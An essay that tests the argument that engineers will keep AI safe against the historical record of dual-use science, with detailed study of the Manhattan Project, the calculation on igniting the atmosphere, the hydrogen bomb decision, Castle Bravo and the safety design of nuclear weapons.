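# Can scientists and engineers be relied on to limit dangerous technologies? The record from nuclear physics to AI

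## The argument from a good record, and how to test it

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and serious harm. Nuclear physics led to both power stations and bombs, and the methods that let biologists grow medicines in bacteria also let them alter germs. Since 1939, scientists in several such fields have recognized that their work could cause harm through misuse or accident, and some of them have set limits on it. They kept results secret, put locks on weapons, worked behind airlocks, or decided not to run an experiment. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest field to face the same problem.

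People who expect AI developers to manage the danger often point to this history. They argue that scientists and engineers built safeguards for earlier dangerous technologies and the catastrophes others predicted did not happen, so the same sort of people will probably manage AI as well. The argument rightly appeals to evidence, but a good record can be strong evidence or nearly worthless, depending on why it is good.

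### What its proponents have said

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and the author of several books on AI, gave the plainest version of this argument in Time in 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had publicly warned about AI. He wrote that controlling the peril from AI "won't be the first time we've succeeded in doing this." His model was biotechnology, which he considered a couple of decades ahead of AI. He cited the rules for recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) that came out of a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. He wrote that these rules "have worked very well", with no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years. He expected human-level AI by 2029, earlier than most practitioners did, but still thought there was time to devise standards for it.

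Brian Gallagher drew the same parallel a few months later in Nautilus' *Will Humans Be Able to Control Computers That Are Smarter Than Us?* (2015). He recalled the fears of two eminent biochemists. Erwin Chargaff of Columbia predicted that future generations would curse his for meddling with genes, and Liebe Cavalieri of Cornell suggested that the Nobel committee refuse all prizes in the field. Gallagher judged that, after innumerable experiments, the worriers had landed "conclusively on the wrong side of history." But he also reported three lapses that came to light in 2014. Old smallpox vials turned up in a cardboard box in a Food and Drug Administration laboratory, workers at the Centers for Disease Control mishandled live anthrax, and the same agency sent another laboratory a shipment in which a deadly H5N1 influenza virus had got mixed with a benign strain. He concluded that precautions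 are always fallible because people and organisations are, a caveat missing from Kurzweil's version.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a broader claim about engineering as a whole. In a chapter of his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He defended the chapter in a January 2019 letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. In the letter, Pinker responded to a standard thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and that turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. He argued that nobody would build such an AI, because nobody builds any complex technology to serve one goal regardless of the consequences. "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard," he wrote. He accused those who warn about AI of imagining an outlandish technology with no safeguards,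 then pointing out that it must have safeguards.

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for a collection of the same year, Pinker adds that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits governments and engineers, who studied the accident statistics and responded with regulations, devices and redesigns. He thinks AI is like any other technology, which engineers develop step by step, test before use and keep adjusting. He says the remedy for an imagined malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer is not to build one.

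The best-known statement of this kind comes from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. According to Lovely (2024), *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, an article in the magazine Jacobin, he said "If it's dangerous, we won't build it" in a public debate against Yoshua Bengio, who shared the award. This was the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun's side won with a swing of 3 percent, according to the organisers' page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023). A month later, in Ynetnews' *'Trust me, I'm an AI expert'*, Erez Firt of the University of Haifa quoted LeCun differently: "If they are not safe, we won't build them in the first place." The famous sentence may therefore be someone's shortened version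 of what LeCun said.

LeCun's meaning is clear, though, because he had been saying the same thing all month. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), published a week before the debate, reports a version of it from a press event in Paris. In a fuller interview by Griffiths (2023), the debate's host, recorded before the speakers went on stage, LeCun said that if a safe version of superhuman AI proved impossible, "we're just not going to build it." The interview is the best version to judge him by because it includes his reasons.

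LeCun argued that superhuman AI will not appear suddenly, because people will have to build it deliberately, starting with systems much less intelligent than humans, which they can run in a closed environment and switch off. He also argued that nobody except bad actors has an incentive to build dangerous machines, because customers will not want them. When Griffiths raised the Manhattan Project, whose physicists went ahead with tests that they thought carried a small chance of enormous harm, LeCun replied that engineers in the 1950s had seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and Project Orion, a nuclear-powered rocket, but everyone dropped both as too dangerous.

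Those examples are weaker than they sound. No rival was about to sell nuclear cars in large numbers, so giving them up required little sacrifice. Orion would have propelled a spacecraft with nuclear explosions, which the 1963 test-ban treaty forbade in the atmosphere and in space, so it ended at least partly because governments bound one another. LeCun also made a testable prediction in that interview. He said that chatbots of the ChatGPT type were "intrinsically unsafe" and that more controllable designs would replace them within five years, which means by the middle of 2028.

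LeCun's favourite comparison is the jet engine. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview with Time, he pointed out that airliners became extremely safe through decades of careful engineering, and that no one in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet. The magazine's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. Pinker's 95 percent also came from engineers studying the statistics of past accidents.

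### The premises

Opponents like to boil all this down to something they can knock over. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a post whose author admits to a heavy bias, has LeCun's side arguing that people feared technology in the past "and all went well". LeCun and Pinker said more than that. A fairer reconstruction has four premises:

1. The people who build a dangerous technology see its hazards in time to act.
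2. The safeguards they build hold.
3. Their restraint survives competition, so that no rival company, army or country drops the safeguards to get ahead.
4. AI is similar enough to the earlier technologies for their record to count.

If all four are true, we can reasonably expect AI developers to keep AI safe. If any one is false, that expectation is unsupported, even if the other three are true. Suppose that foresight, sound safeguards and restraint under competition each occurred in four out of five episodes, independently of one another. All three would then occur together in only about half of the episodes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51), so a history with a great deal of responsible behaviour can still give poor odds.

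The proponents rely on different parts of the list. Kurzweil's evidence is about whether safeguards hold, and he more or less assumes the similarity to AI. Pinker's point about the safety guard is that engineers foresee the obvious dangers before the product ships. LeCun's "We won't build it" is reassuring only if "we" includes everyone who is able to build it. He thinks it does, on the grounds that dangerous products do not sell.

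The premise about foresight also has a gap, because builders can see a hazard and keep quiet about it. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) cites the tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and the oil companies, which rejected concerns about the climate while knowing better. He argues that AI developers have the same conflict of interest when they judge their own products. Yampolskiy is firmly on one side of this dispute and calls some of his opponents deniers, but the two industries still belong in the history, and a list of successes such as Asilomar and the jet engine leaves them out.

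### Safeguards and hazards

A safeguard is any measure that limits the harm a technology can do. There are four kinds, and the proponents' examples include all of them.

A *built-in limit* is a design feature that restricts what the technology itself can do. Gallagher describes one from the Asilomar rules, which required biologists to use microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Similarly, LeCun wants engineers to hard-wire objectives into an AI system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. *Containment* means barriers that keep a hazardous thing inside the place where it is studied or used, such as the airlocks and ventilation systems of a biology laboratory, or the closed computing environment in which LeCun would develop his early systems. *Access control* means rules or devices that restrict who can use a technology or learn how it works, such as the encrypted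 safeguards against unauthorised use of AI that Kurzweil mentions. *Abstention* is a decision not to build a thing or not to run an experiment, either temporarily, which is called a moratorium, or indefinitely.

These kinds of safeguard are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. A weakened microbe stays weak after someone carries it out of the building on a sleeve, but an airlock can't contain a microbe that is already outside. Restricting access to knowledge works until the knowledge spreads. Abstention lasts only as long as the least willing party goes along with it, so it is the safeguard most exposed to competition. Anyone assessing a claim that "the safeguards worked" in a given episode therefore needs to know which ones worked.

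Hazards also differ in how well people understand them. A *known hazard* is one whose mechanism people understand well enough to predict when harm will occur and to test a safeguard against it. Jet engines are a known hazard today because engineers know how a turbine blade fails and can run an engine on the ground until one does. A *novel hazard* is one whose mechanism people do not yet understand, so nobody can fully test a safeguard before it is needed. Research can turn a novel hazard into a known one, as it did with recombinant DNA. LeCun told Griffiths that asking for safe AI now is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because no one has yet invented the design that would need to be made safe. He meant this as reassurance, but it also fairly describes a novel hazard, and most of the successes that he and Pinker cite involve known ones.

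### Four questions for any episode

It is more useful to examine the episodes one at a time, asking the same questions about each, than to argue about the record as a whole. General arguments don't settle the question, because one side will always cite Asilomar and the other will cite Chernobyl, as Firt does.

*Did the people involved foresee the hazard?* A yes requires a warning made before the harm by someone in a position to do something about it. Later recollections aren't enough, because many people remember afterwards that they had a bad feeling.

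*Was a safeguard in place before anyone needed it?* People can foresee a danger years before they prepare for it. A written rule counts only from the date people started to follow it.

*Did the safeguard hold under pressure?* The pressure may come from a war, a rival, a deadline, career concerns, or the boredom of repeating the same precautions every day for years. If an episode involved no pressure, nobody knows whether the safeguard would have held under it.

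*Did everyone who mattered adopt it?* Who matters depends on the hazard. One careless factory is a local problem if a bad batch can poison only its own buyers, but if a single laboratory could start an epidemic, everyone with the skill to do so matters, including those who never came to the meeting.

Together, the questions cover foresight, the strength of safeguards and restraint under competition. Answering them cannot settle whether AI is similar enough to the older technologies. That depends largely on whether AI's hazards are known or novel, which the history of other fields cannot show on its own.

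### What a clean record can prove

A *clean record* is a period, such as Kurzweil's 39 years, in which nobody observed serious harm, whether or not the safeguards were the reason. A *near miss*, an event in which people escape serious harm by a narrow margin or by luck, does not count against the record. For example, a record stays clean if a forgotten box of smallpox vials infects nobody.

Suppose that a serious accident has the same chance p in every year, and that one year has no influence on the next. The chance of getting through 39 years without an accident is then (1 − p)^39. A larger p makes such a run less likely, and at some point the run becomes so unlikely that p can hardly be that large. By convention statisticians often draw the line at 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^39 = 0.05 gives p = 0.074, so after 39 clean years the true risk could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high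 as about 7 percent a year. There is a shortcut known as the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of clean years. It gives 3/39, or 7.7 percent, which is close enough. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.)

The clean record alone cannot rule out a risk of 7 percent a year, though the true risk may have been zero. At 7 percent a year, the probability of an accident in the next ten years would be slightly more than one half. Lowering the ceiling to 1 percent takes about 300 clean years, and lowering it to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. After ten clean years, which is a long time in AI, the ceiling is still 26 percent. If the accident in question would kill everybody, nobody would be left to observe a record that included it, so any record people can examine will be clean.

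Years are also a crude unit, because accidents come from experiments, flights or shipments, and the number of these per year changes. Suppose half of all the experiments in a 39-year record took place in its last five years, as could easily happen in a growing field. The rule of three, applied to experiments instead of years, gives an upper limit of three expected accidents for a set of experiments as large as the whole record. Five more years at the recent pace would include half that many experiments, so the limit would be 1.5 expected accidents, or 0.3 a year. The chance of an accident in any one year could then be as high as about 26 percent, compared with 7 percent when counting by calendar years.

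Counting experiments can mislead in the other direction, by making the risk look too low. A million harmless experiments put the ceiling on the risk at three in a million per experiment. But if 999,970 of them were routine and only 30 could have hurt anyone, the ceiling for that riskier kind is about 10 percent. The years may also differ in kind. Both Kurzweil and Gallagher mention that the recombinant-DNA guidelines were revised repeatedly, so the clean record covers changing experiments done under different sets of rules.

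All of this concerns how large the risk might have been, but Kurzweil claimed that the rules *worked*. We can test that claim with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented but plausible rates, that the yearly risk was 0.5 percent with effective safeguards and 5 percent without them. The chance of 39 clean years is then 0.995^39 = 0.82 if the safeguards were effective and 0.95^39 = 0.135 if they were not. The ratio is about 6 to 1 in favour of "effective", so someone who started at even odds should now be about 86 percent confident that the safeguards worked. If the calculation stopped here, Kurzweil would have a decent case.

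It assumes, however, that the hazard was real. Suppose there was a 90 percent chance that spliced microbes of the sort people were making could not have started an epidemic whatever anyone did. If they couldn't, the record would be clean with or without good rules. The chance of 39 clean years becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.982 with effective safeguards and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.914 without them, and the ratio drops to about 1.08. Someone who started at even odds that the safeguards were effective moves to only 52 percent. They have learned almost nothing about whether the rules were any good, but their confidence that the hazard was imaginary has risen from 90 to about 95 percent.

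Gallagher writes, a few lines apart, that the worriers were on the wrong side of history and that biologists have so far prevented the doom by being extremely careful. Both claims can be true if the worriers' only mistake was to demand a ban. But to draw a lesson for AI, a reader has to know how much of the good outcome came from care and how much from a hazard that was smaller than people feared. We can't determine that from the absence of accidents.

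To tell whether a safeguard prevented harm or there was little danger to begin with, it helps to have independent evidence that the hazard was real, a comparison with people who worked without the safeguard, or a near miss in which the safeguard visibly worked. By that standard, a year without a nuclear weapons disaster is better evidence that safeguards worked than a year without a disaster involving genetically engineered bacteria, because the bomb was known to be dangerous after August 1945.

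## Nuclear physicists, 1939–1954: secrecy, a risk calculated correctly and one calculated wrongly

Long before August 1945, the physicists who built the bomb understood how dangerous it would be. Over fifteen years, a fairly small group, many of them refugees from Hitler, had to decide whether to publish what they knew, how to run the first reactor, whether a test could destroy the world, whether to oppose their own weapons, and how big a blast to prepare for. They foresaw most of the dangers, but were much less successful at getting everyone who mattered to act on their warnings, and they once got the physics wrong.

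### Szilárd's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a neutron (one of the particles in an atom's nucleus) split an atom and released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, then four, and the energy released would grow explosively. Szilárd had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, so he saw the military use at once. In 1934 he applied for a patent and then asked the British government to keep it secret. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), a case study by an Oxford philosopher, concludes that the patent had very few strategic consequences.

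The idea of a nuclear chain reaction was easy to keep secret while almost nobody had thought of it. Ord counts only two people who had it in six years, Szilárd and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. In December 1938 Otto Hahn in Germany discovered fission, the splitting of uranium by neutrons, and the news became public the next month. Within about a week Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer had each realised that a chain reaction might be possible. Szilárd had planned to reach Fermi and Joliot-Curie first and ask them to keep quiet, but he was ill with a bad cold.

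Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down an unlikely possibility, while Szilárd thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. In March 1939 they met with Edward Teller, a Hungarian émigré like Szilárd, to decide whether to publish their results. Szilárd and Teller voted against publishing, and Fermi gave way. Joliot-Curie's team had no part in that vote and refused to wait. They published in Nature on 18 March and again on 22 April, when they reported that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed.

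Ord connects this to the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several groups can act alone, the group most optimistic about the consequences decides for everyone. Joliot-Curie wanted credit for his team's work, and Niels Bohr, Europe's most respected physicist after Einstein, opposed secrecy because he thought open science could overcome national quarrels. Szilárd needed all of them to agree, but he had no way to reward or punish them.

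Szilárd had more success in the United States in 1940. Louis Turner, a physicist who had worked out how uranium could yield a new explosive element (now called plutonium), asked him whether to publish and agreed to hold the paper back. Szilárd also persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. But Edwin McMillan's group published its discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and other physicists protested. The Americans kept the discovery of plutonium itself secret, and systematic censorship eventually replaced individual persuasion.

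Fermi's silence about his graphite measurements is the best candidate for a real success of secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Graphite works if it is pure enough, and so does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. German physicists measured graphite, probably with impure samples, and wrongly rejected it. They relied instead on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Ord concludes that Fermi's silence "probably forced" this reliance.

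Ord's own footnote weakens the claim. Soviet physicists published accurate graphite figures in the Physical Review, a leading American journal, in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. A paper by Fermi might have attracted more attention, but nobody can know. There is also evidence that the German army learned in 1941 that impurities were the problem with graphite and still preferred heavy water because purifying graphite looked expensive. If so, Fermi's unpublished paper mattered less than Ord suggests.

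Katja Grace studied Szilárd's efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, to check whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have made much difference, because the project was far behind for other reasons. This reading is more defensible, because the project had so many causes of failure that it is hard to give much credit to one unpublished paper. Ord himself lists several: many of Germany's best physicists had emigrated, the remaining ones used an inefficient reactor layout until 1945, and they never made the case for a huge programme.

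Secrecy failed badly against the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists guessed that an American bomb project existed when prominent names disappeared from the journals. Klaus Fuchs, who worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory in New Mexico, gave the Soviets detailed designs. The official American history, released in August 1945, accidentally mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of fission products that can stop a reactor. The second edition left the sentence out, and Soviet readers who compared the editions line by line learned from the omission that the problem was important.

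Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep quiet, but at the same time he persuaded Einstein to write to President Roosevelt, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter, dated 2 August 1939, with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Grace and Ord both give it a smaller role. The committee that Roosevelt set up achieved little, and Ord dates the serious commitment to 1942, after British scientists had argued for it.

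### The first reactor

The first reactor was a much simpler safety problem. Fermi's team built it in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground, as a stack of graphite blocks with lumps of uranium inside. The chain reaction could have grown too fast for anyone to stop, but the team knew how to calculate its growth before they started.

The key quantity is the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1 the reaction dies out, at exactly 1 it is steady, and above 1 it grows. Suppose k = 1.001, so each generation is 0.1 percent larger than the last. In a graphite reactor a neutron lives for about a thousandth of a second before it causes another fission or is lost. The time the reaction takes to grow by a factor of 2.7 is roughly the neutron lifetime divided by (k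 − 1):

0.001 s ÷ 0.001 = 1 second.

At that rate, the power would grow by a factor of about 10^26 in a minute if the reactor could survive that long, too fast for anyone to control by hand.

Fortunately, about 0.65 percent of the neutrons arrive late. They come from radioactive fragments that fission leaves behind, which release them after an average delay of about 13 seconds. Physicists in Washington had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939. They are rare, but the wait is so long that they dominate the average:

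0.001 s + (0.0065 × 12.7 s) ≈ 0.084 seconds.

Dividing by 0.001 again gives a growth time of about 84 seconds. A fuller calculation, which treats the different fragments separately, gives roughly a minute. By either estimate, a person has time to push in a rod. Growth is this slow only while k stays below about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons (the ones that fission releases immediately) can sustain the growth without the delayed ones, and growth becomes fast again.

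Fermi's team controlled k with rods covered in cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. George Weil moved one rod by hand. Another would drop in automatically if the neutron count passed a set limit. A third hung from a rope, and Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut it. Three men waited above the pile to pour a cadmium solution over it if all the rods failed.

On the morning of 2 December 1942 the automatic safety rod dropped into the reactor because someone had set its limit too low, and Fermi sent everybody to lunch. That afternoon the reactor ran with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of about 1.0006 and produced half a watt.

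The team knew about this hazard and had independent safeguards in place before they needed them. Wartime pressure still affected one important choice, the reactor's location. They had meant to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, approved the campus site without asking the university's president. An accident could have contaminated part of Chicago, but it would not have caused an explosion like Hiroshima's. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) explains that a bomb can't use a moderator because slowing the neutrons takes too long for an explosive chain reaction.

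### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In July 1942 Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to work on bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and five others among them. Teller wanted to use a fission bomb to start fusion in a tank of heavy hydrogen, joining light nuclei as the sun does. He then asked whether the heat might also start fusion in the air's nitrogen. If that reaction sustained itself, a single test could burn Earth's whole atmosphere.

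Oppenheimer took the idea seriously enough to travel by train to see Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". He told the science journalist John Horgan this in a 1991 interview, in which he also called the worry "absolute nonsense" (Horgan 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*).

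The fullest surviving calculation is a classified Los Alamos report of August 1946, LA-602, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. Wiescher and Langanke explain its reasoning in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024). A fire can spread through the air only if newly heated air produces energy faster than it loses it. Pairs of nitrogen nuclei would produce energy by fusing, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy for single particles) per reaction. The heated air loses energy when electrons pass close to nuclei and give off X-rays, which escape because cool air is transparent to them.

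Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated it. They based the chance of fusion on the physical size of the nuclei, in effect assuming that every direct hit at high enough energy caused a reaction. They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the safety factor. The air could burn if this factor fell below 1.

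The ratio of energy lost to energy produced by fusion never fell to 1, but it came down to about 1.6 at a temperature of around 10 MeV, or more than 100 billion degrees Celsius. At that temperature, fusion would replace about 63 percent of the energy being lost. If the true reaction rate had been 60 percent higher than the assumed one, the margin would have disappeared.

Temperature provided a more comforting margin. Wiescher and Langanke say nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, so a bomb would fall short of the temperature needed to ignite it by a factor of more than ten thousand. LA-602 also found that heating enough air would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, and that another process would drain energy from the electrons in so large a volume of hot air.

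"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is more tentative than its main result suggests. The nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, draws attention to its last page, which few people seem to read. That page allows for a remote possibility that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory basis in experiment.

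LA-602 came thirteen months after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, on 16 July 1945. Before the test, the physicists had Bethe's estimate and some further calculations, but no measurements of the relevant fusion rates. Konopinski and Teller reportedly wrote a paper in 1943 on whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but Wellerstein has found only a reference to it. Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer had agreed in 1942 that experiments were necessary, but physicists didn't measure the rates directly until the early 1950s, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told him directly why they were wanted. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed.

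So the answer was right, and the experiments are far better evidence of that than the world's survival. It is harder to judge how confident the physicists should have been in July 1945. Bethe's "absolute nonsense" remark came almost half a century later, after he had spent decades rebutting the idea, and Wellerstein suspects that he was playing down the earlier concern. In a March 1946 article for the public, Bethe (1946) called similar worries "very well taken" and said they needed detailed examination. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they were extrapolating further from known facts, but he was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time and so had a reason to say this.

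The famous odds of three in a million have a weaker basis. They come from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage, which says Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth were more than about three in a million, and that calculation showed it to be slightly less. Horgan's version changes this to one in three million, about nine times smaller.

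Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. LA-602 gives only a ratio of energy loss to energy gain, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a probability of disaster. Compton may have had a threshold in mind that he or Buck later remembered as a calculated result. It would be a mistake to cite the number as the physicists' calculation.

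Ord objects to who did the checking. Secrecy ruled out external review, and the people who judged the risk wanted the bomb to work. Teller and Konopinski, for example, attended the Berkeley meeting, worked on fusion weapons, and signed the 1946 report. Ord would have liked one team to do the calculation independently and another to argue against going ahead. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, made a related objection in 1946, before the first underwater test, when he wrote to Bethe that to an outsider the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak."

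Even a careful American decision wouldn't have been enough, because if Teller had been right, a German test could also have ignited the atmosphere. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German project, never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction was certain to stay under control.

### Advice that governments rejected

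Germany surrendered in May 1945, which removed the reason many scientists had for joining the project. In June, James Franck, another Nobel laureate, chaired a committee at the Chicago laboratory that sent the War Department a report opposing a surprise atomic attack on Japan. Franck and his six colleagues, Szilárd among them, argued that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years. They also argued that using the bomb without warning would start an arms race and make international control harder to negotiate. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island.

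The government's scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilárd then organised a petition to President Truman, dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. He and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. The petition went through official channels, where General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, delayed it. It reached the War Department on 1 August, while Truman was abroad, and he probably never saw it. Groves had once wanted to imprison Szilárd as a security risk, according to Physics Today, but Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, stopped him.

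Ord calls both the petition and the search for a demonstration well-thought-out efforts that failed. The warnings were good forecasts, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. But taking the advice might not have prevented the arms race, because Soviet scientists already had American designs from their spies. Ord does note, however, that they scaled up their programme straight after Hiroshima.

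The next attempt came from people with much more influence. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. All eight members present, including Oppenheimer, the chairman, advised against the programme. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon, because its power had no obvious limit and it might become "a weapon of genocide". They believed the existing stock of atomic bombs could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned the weapon, but they wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

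Most of the commissioners agreed with the scientists, but on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He decided this because his advisers had told him that the Soviet Union could probably build one too.

The scientists' own abstention from work on the hydrogen bomb did not last either. Bethe, who had checked Teller's worry about the atmosphere, set out his objections to the weapon in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe 1950), an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Fermi was back at Los Alamos working on the bomb that summer, and Bethe joined later, after the Korean War began. Once Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951, many of those who had objected saw no point in holding out.

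The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some fusion nine months later and a true two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. That counts against the idea that the United States could have stopped the race by example. It is weaker evidence about the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed, because nobody offered it.

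### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first deliverable hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, meaning the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. They got 15. (Ord gives the prediction as 5 megatons, and press reports at the time gave a range of four to six.)

The designers misjudged the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. Lithium has two common forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. A fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart, which also produces tritium and releases another neutron to continue the process. The designers had assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing useful, so they removed much of it and treated the rest as inert. According to Ord, the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

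Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands more than 100 miles away. On Rongelap, where children played in it, people developed burns and lost their hair, and the Americans took about two days to evacuate them. The fallout reached about 240 Marshall Islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew of a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Many of the Rongelap children later developed thyroid tumours, and Lekoj Anjain, who was one at the time of the test, died of leukaemia at 19. *Experiment in Annihilation*, an early account of the test, referred to the radioactive poisoning of several hundred people.

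The miscalculation was one of several causes. The planners knew that fallout was dangerous. The Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away before much smaller tests in 1946, but it left them at home in 1954. The test commanders also went ahead after forecasts showed the winds becoming less favourable. Even a 6-megaton explosion would have produced a great deal of fallout, though the larger yield made it worse and spread it further.

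Ord uses Castle Bravo to question the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. The Los Alamos scientists had spent longer on the Bravo prediction and knew more about fusion, but they were still wrong by a factor of about three. He argues that when the whole world is at stake, the chance of a major calculation error should be below 1 percent, and he doubts, given Bravo, that the team met that standard in 1945.

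This is a good argument against relying on the physicists' confidence, but the two calculations had different aims. LA-602 tried to find the worst case. It assumed that nitrogen would react at a rate near the physical maximum, because the true rate was unknown. The Bravo team tried to predict the most likely yield, and they set the contribution of lithium-7 at zero. Had they calculated the largest possible yield, with everything in the fuel taking part, they would have had a reason to clear a much wider area.

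This defence may not cover the Trinity test. The surviving worst-case calculation dates from a year later, and without the 1943 paper nobody can tell how cautious the earlier assumptions were.

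## Locks and safety devices in nuclear weapons, 1957–1992

After Castle Bravo, hydrogen bombs went onto bombers and missiles that crews kept ready for immediate use. Their designers had to ensure that a weapon would always work when the president ordered its use and would never go off at any other time. These demands conflict, because almost any device that can block an accidental explosion can also fail and block an intended one. When engineers proposed an extra safety switch for missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that it would make the warheads less reliable, according to Weaver, in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. Weaver is an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which designs the parts that arm and fire American nuclear weapons.

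### Sealed weapons

Crews kept the nuclear core of early atomic bombs apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, so a crash could set off the ordinary explosives without causing a nuclear explosion. Weaver counts more than 30 accidents and incidents between 1951 and 1960, so this simple safeguard mattered a great deal.

In the late 1950s designers began sealing the core inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed weapons were quicker to use. Wolfgang (2012) points out in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that they could also go on missiles, where nobody can insert a core in flight. But the military had given up the safeguard of keeping the core separate, which an accident could hardly defeat, and engineers had to replace it with switches.

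An accident could now cause a nuclear explosion in two ways. First, a crash or fire could detonate the high explosive around the core. In normal use, this explosive goes off at many points at once and squeezes the core evenly. If it goes off at only one point, the squeeze is lopsided and should blow the core apart before much of a chain reaction can develop. A weapon is *one-point safe* if a detonation that starts at any single point has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield above that of four pounds of TNT. The American rule also requires this safety to come from the design of the nuclear parts, without any added device, so it is a built-in limit in the strictest sense.

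Second, the electrical system could fire all the detonators together, as it would in war. One-point safety would not prevent a nuclear explosion in that case, because the bomb would be working as designed.

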